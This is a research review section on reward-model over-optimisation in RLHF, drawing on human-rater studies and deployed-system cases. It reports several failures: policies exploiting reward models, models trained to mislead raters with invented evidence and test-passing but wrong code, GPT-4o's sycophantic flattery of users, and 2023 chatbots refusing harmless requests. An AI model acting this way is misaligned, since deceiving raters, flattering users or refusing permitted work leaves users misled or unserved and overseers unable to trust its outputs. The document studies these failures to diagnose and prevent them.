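- Report the proxy reward and the accuracy directly, without dividing by their starting values, and compare policies at the same KL divergence from the original model.

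Researchers could also test the mechanism by changing the entropy of the starting policy while keeping both penalties fixed, for example by rewarding varied outputs during the first stage. If low entropy causes the damage, policies with more varied outputs should suffer less.

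## Evidence from human raters and systems in use

New labels can correct a reward model only if the raters judge well, which experiments with a gold model take for granted. With human raters there are two separate sources of error. Let $r^*(y)$ be the true reward of output $y$, $h(y)$ the reward implied by raters' choices, and $\hat r(y)$ the reward model's score. Then

$$\hat r(y) - r^*(y) = \underbrace{\hat r(y) - h(y)}_{\text{copying error}} + \underbrace{h(y) - r^*(y)}_{\text{rater error}}.$$

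Theories of coverage and pessimism deal with copying error and assume that rater error is zero.

### Summaries that raters came to dislike

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) was an early demonstration of over-optimisation with human judges. The OpenAI team collected about 65,000 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts, fitted reward models to them and trained policies with PPO. With moderate optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries.

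The team then trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, using weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With harder optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less while the reward model predicted that they would like them more, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices. Human preference therefore rose and then fell, the same shape as gold-reward curves.

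At a KL divergence of about 250, the summaries had almost all converged on one misspelt template. The summary of a post about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", went on to a complaint about negative effects on the lease, and ended with a plea for help. Summaries of posts about gymnastics, unemployment and a roommate's rent used nearly the same wording. Each summary still gave the gist of its post. The policies used for the main results had divergences of only 14 to 18.

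Tests of the final reward models suggest that the begging came from errors in how they scored summaries. The researchers added "What should I do?" to good summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered version higher about 66% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so about 25% of the time. But a larger reward model doesn't remove every error of this kind. In 42% of cases, the larger model scored a post's title higher when it was written twice, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

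Labellers could easily tell the template was bad, so that failure was mostly copying error. Better outputs are harder to judge. Labellers agreed with each other on 71% of pairs written by the larger imitation-trained model, but on only 60% of pairs written by the larger feedback-trained policy, with a standard error of about 6 points. The reward model's agreement with labellers also fell, from 70% to 62%. Part of a drop in a reward model's accuracy during training may therefore come from the pairs being closer in quality.

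### Wrong answers that raters approved

Measuring rater error requires tasks with known correct answers, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Raters could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the programming task, raters had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests.

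The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO and had 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judge outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and a general one fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

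| Task and reward | Change in approval | Rater error | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up wrong more than half the time, partly because a rating of "unsure" counted as rejecting the output. The figures also imply that raters rejected more correct answers. If correctness had not changed, the share of all answers that were wrong but approved would have risen by 10.8 percentage points, and the share that were correct and approved would have fallen by 4.8 points.

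Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer obvious faults. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

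Wen and colleagues also used PPO to train models on true correctness. Correctness rose, and the rate at which raters approved wrong outputs rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This is good evidence that the imperfect rewards, rather than PPO itself, caused most of the damage.

The reading results do not separate copying error from rater error, because a policy could exploit both. The programming reward separates them better, because its two fixed tests work the same way on familiar and unfamiliar programs and so have no gaps in coverage. Wen and colleagues chose these tests because raters in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The programming result shows that optimising for a shortcut that raters use can produce outputs that fool them. However, the failure was in a hand-written test, so it is not evidence of how learned reward models generalise.

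The experiment compared only two points, before and after training, so it can't show where correctness would peak. The programming result comes from only ten raters and is only just statistically significant ($p = 0.049$). Raters with more time would probably make fewer mistakes, although many real ratings come from people who spend even less time.

### Errors that more labels reproduce

Suppose a reference policy gives a plain correct answer 50% of the time, an obviously wrong answer 40% of the time and a polished wrong answer 10% of the time. Polish impresses raters more than correctness does, so their choices imply scores of 1, 0 and 2 respectively. With unlimited comparisons, a reward model learns these scores exactly. The KL-penalised policy then gives the polished wrong answer more often as the penalty weakens.

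| Penalty $\beta$ | Correct | Polished but wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 50% | 10% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 54% | 30% | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 57% | 1.53 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 91% | 1.91 |

Correctness rises and then falls, as true reward did in the two-drug example, but here the dataset covers every kind of output and copying error is zero. A pessimistic method has almost no uncertainty to penalise, and an ensemble would agree on the wrong scores. A strong KL penalty limits the harm by limiting all change, which holds back real improvements as well as polished mistakes. Relabelling in rounds would show raters more polished mistakes, which they would again prefer.

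In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most labellers make.

Holding back some human data for testing also fails to expose the raters' misjudgements, because the held-back data contains them too. It can, however, show where a reward model fails to reproduce the raters' judgements. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half, optimised a policy against a reward model fitted to one half, and scored the policy with a model fitted to the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second.

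Correcting rater error requires different evidence, such as full test suites or experts without time limits. The reading dataset's correct answers, for example, came from three to five people with unlimited time. Automatic detection may be difficult. A classifier based on a model's internal activations had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but Wen and colleagues' adaptation of it did little better than chance on their own programming model.

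### Raters who judge by different criteria

Even raters who judge accurately by their own standards can produce a misleading reward model, because most reward models give each output a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the rater is and which instructions the rater was following.

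In an example from one paper, three groups of raters value three outputs differently. Each rater always picks whichever of two outputs they value more.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 30% of raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 10% of raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 60% | 65% | 25% |
| Fitted Bradley-Terry score | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

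A has by far the highest average value, and 60% of raters prefer it to each alternative. But the reward model ranks B first by a small margin. At $\beta = 0.1$, that margin multiplies B's probability relative to A's by about 4.

To see why, let $p(a,c)$ be the share of raters who prefer output $a$ to output $c$. Setting the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss to zero gives

$$\sum_{c \ne a} \sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \ne a} p(a,c) \quad\text{for every output } a.$$

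The fitted scores must reproduce each output's total share of wins, so the output that wins most overall gets the highest score. This ranking is the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. B comes first because it beats C 90% of the time. If the dataset had contained only A and B, the fit would have ranked A first, so the choice of other outputs in the dataset can reverse the ranking of two outputs.

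The theorem already assumes unlimited data, as well as equally frequent pairs and a model that can score every output separately, so more comparisons can't solve the problem. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. If B were instead worth 1 to the first half and −3 to the rest, its average would be −1. Raters split evenly between A and B in both cases, so the comparisons can't show which output has the higher average value.

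Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to raters who disagree still ranks outputs by their average value if the variation between raters has the same distribution for every output and is independent across outputs. Average value is a debatable goal, because it gives the most influence to people with extreme preferences.

The researchers tested the effect on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The prompt usually revealed which criterion applied, so a reward model could learn when to use each. To hide the criterion, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite criterion. They then measured how often reward models scored a harmful reply above a safe one on *jailbreak* prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training.

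| Reward model | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious score from a distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row uses the proposed remedy, which predicts a range of scores for each reply and ranks replies by the bottom 1% of that range. A reply that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range, so its bottom 1% is low. This resembles the pessimism used in offline learning, but the spread represents disagreement between judgements and need not shrink as the dataset grows. The experiment tested only the reward models' scores, without training a policy against them.

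### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly *sycophantic*: it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Lambert gives an example in which the model encouraged a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet.

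OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May, it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

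It is unclear how new it was to use these ratings. The first explanation describes them as an ordinary part of training, but Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who also worked on the 2020 summarisation study, understood this to be the first time the company had used them as an extra reward. He considered any use of thumbs-up data risky, according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a collection of reactions to the episode.

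Several checks failed to stop the release:

- Automated tests of capability and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem.

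OpenAI gave the positive user trial more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had used as a reward. If users reward agreement, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a trial that measures those ratings, just as a gold model can miss errors it shares with a proxy.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testing and to let volunteers try some models before release. In its first explanation, OpenAI also said it planned to favour long-term user satisfaction when collecting feedback. This would change what the labels measure, which collecting more thumbs ratings would not do.

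### A reward that favoured goblins

A 2026 case involved a harmless habit that was much easier to count. Beginning with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures unusually often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal meant to identify good answers accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of other responses.

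The habit also spread to responses without that personality. OpenAI attributes this to later training, which reused some of the rewarded text as examples and so reinforced the habit. According to *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI retired the personality in March, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. Correcting a reward may therefore come too late if its effects are already in the next model's training data.

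The GPT-4o and goblin rewards both relied on judgements of what makes an answer good, so developers could not find the flaw by reading a rule. In an example Wen and colleagues cite, by contrast, a hand-written scoring rule rewarded a simulated racing boat for hitting targets, and the boat circled and hit the same one repeatedly. Inspecting that rule is enough to find the loophole, and rewriting the rule may close it. When a reward comes from people's judgements, developers may first have to find the unwanted preference in the data.

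Hand-written measures are not necessarily safer than learned reward models. Stiennon and colleagues also selected summaries by ROUGE, a formula that counts the words shared with a human-written summary. As they chose from more candidates, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their reward models.

### Cause and frequency in case reports

A case report can show that a failure occurred in a real system, but it is usually weaker evidence about the cause. GPT-4o's behaviour changed with the update and improved when OpenAI withdrew it, so something in the update was almost certainly responsible. But the update contained several changes, and OpenAI reported no runs that removed them one at a time, so the report does not establish how much each one contributed. The thumbs ratings and the interaction that OpenAI proposes are both plausible explanations.

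The evidence is better in the goblin case, because the mentions were concentrated in one personality and declined when OpenAI retired it. The decline shows that many of the mentions came from that personality, but not that the reward produced them, since retiring the personality also removed its instructions. Training the same model with and without the reward signal would test this directly. Lambert urges similar caution about chatbots that in 2023 refused harmless requests, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. Data-collection guidelines and the models' instructions also contributed to these refusals, which critics blamed on "too much RLHF".

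Case reports provide even less information about frequency. Companies investigate failures that someone notices and choose which investigations to publish. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over the previous year, but counting withdrawals wouldn't give a failure rate, because other updates may have had milder versions of the same problem. Extreme flattery and stray mentions of goblins are also unusually noticeable. The convincing wrong answers that Wen and colleagues studied would attract few complaints, and some would get a thumbs-up. To estimate how often such failures occur, auditors would have to sample outputs at random from every release and have experts check them without a time limit.
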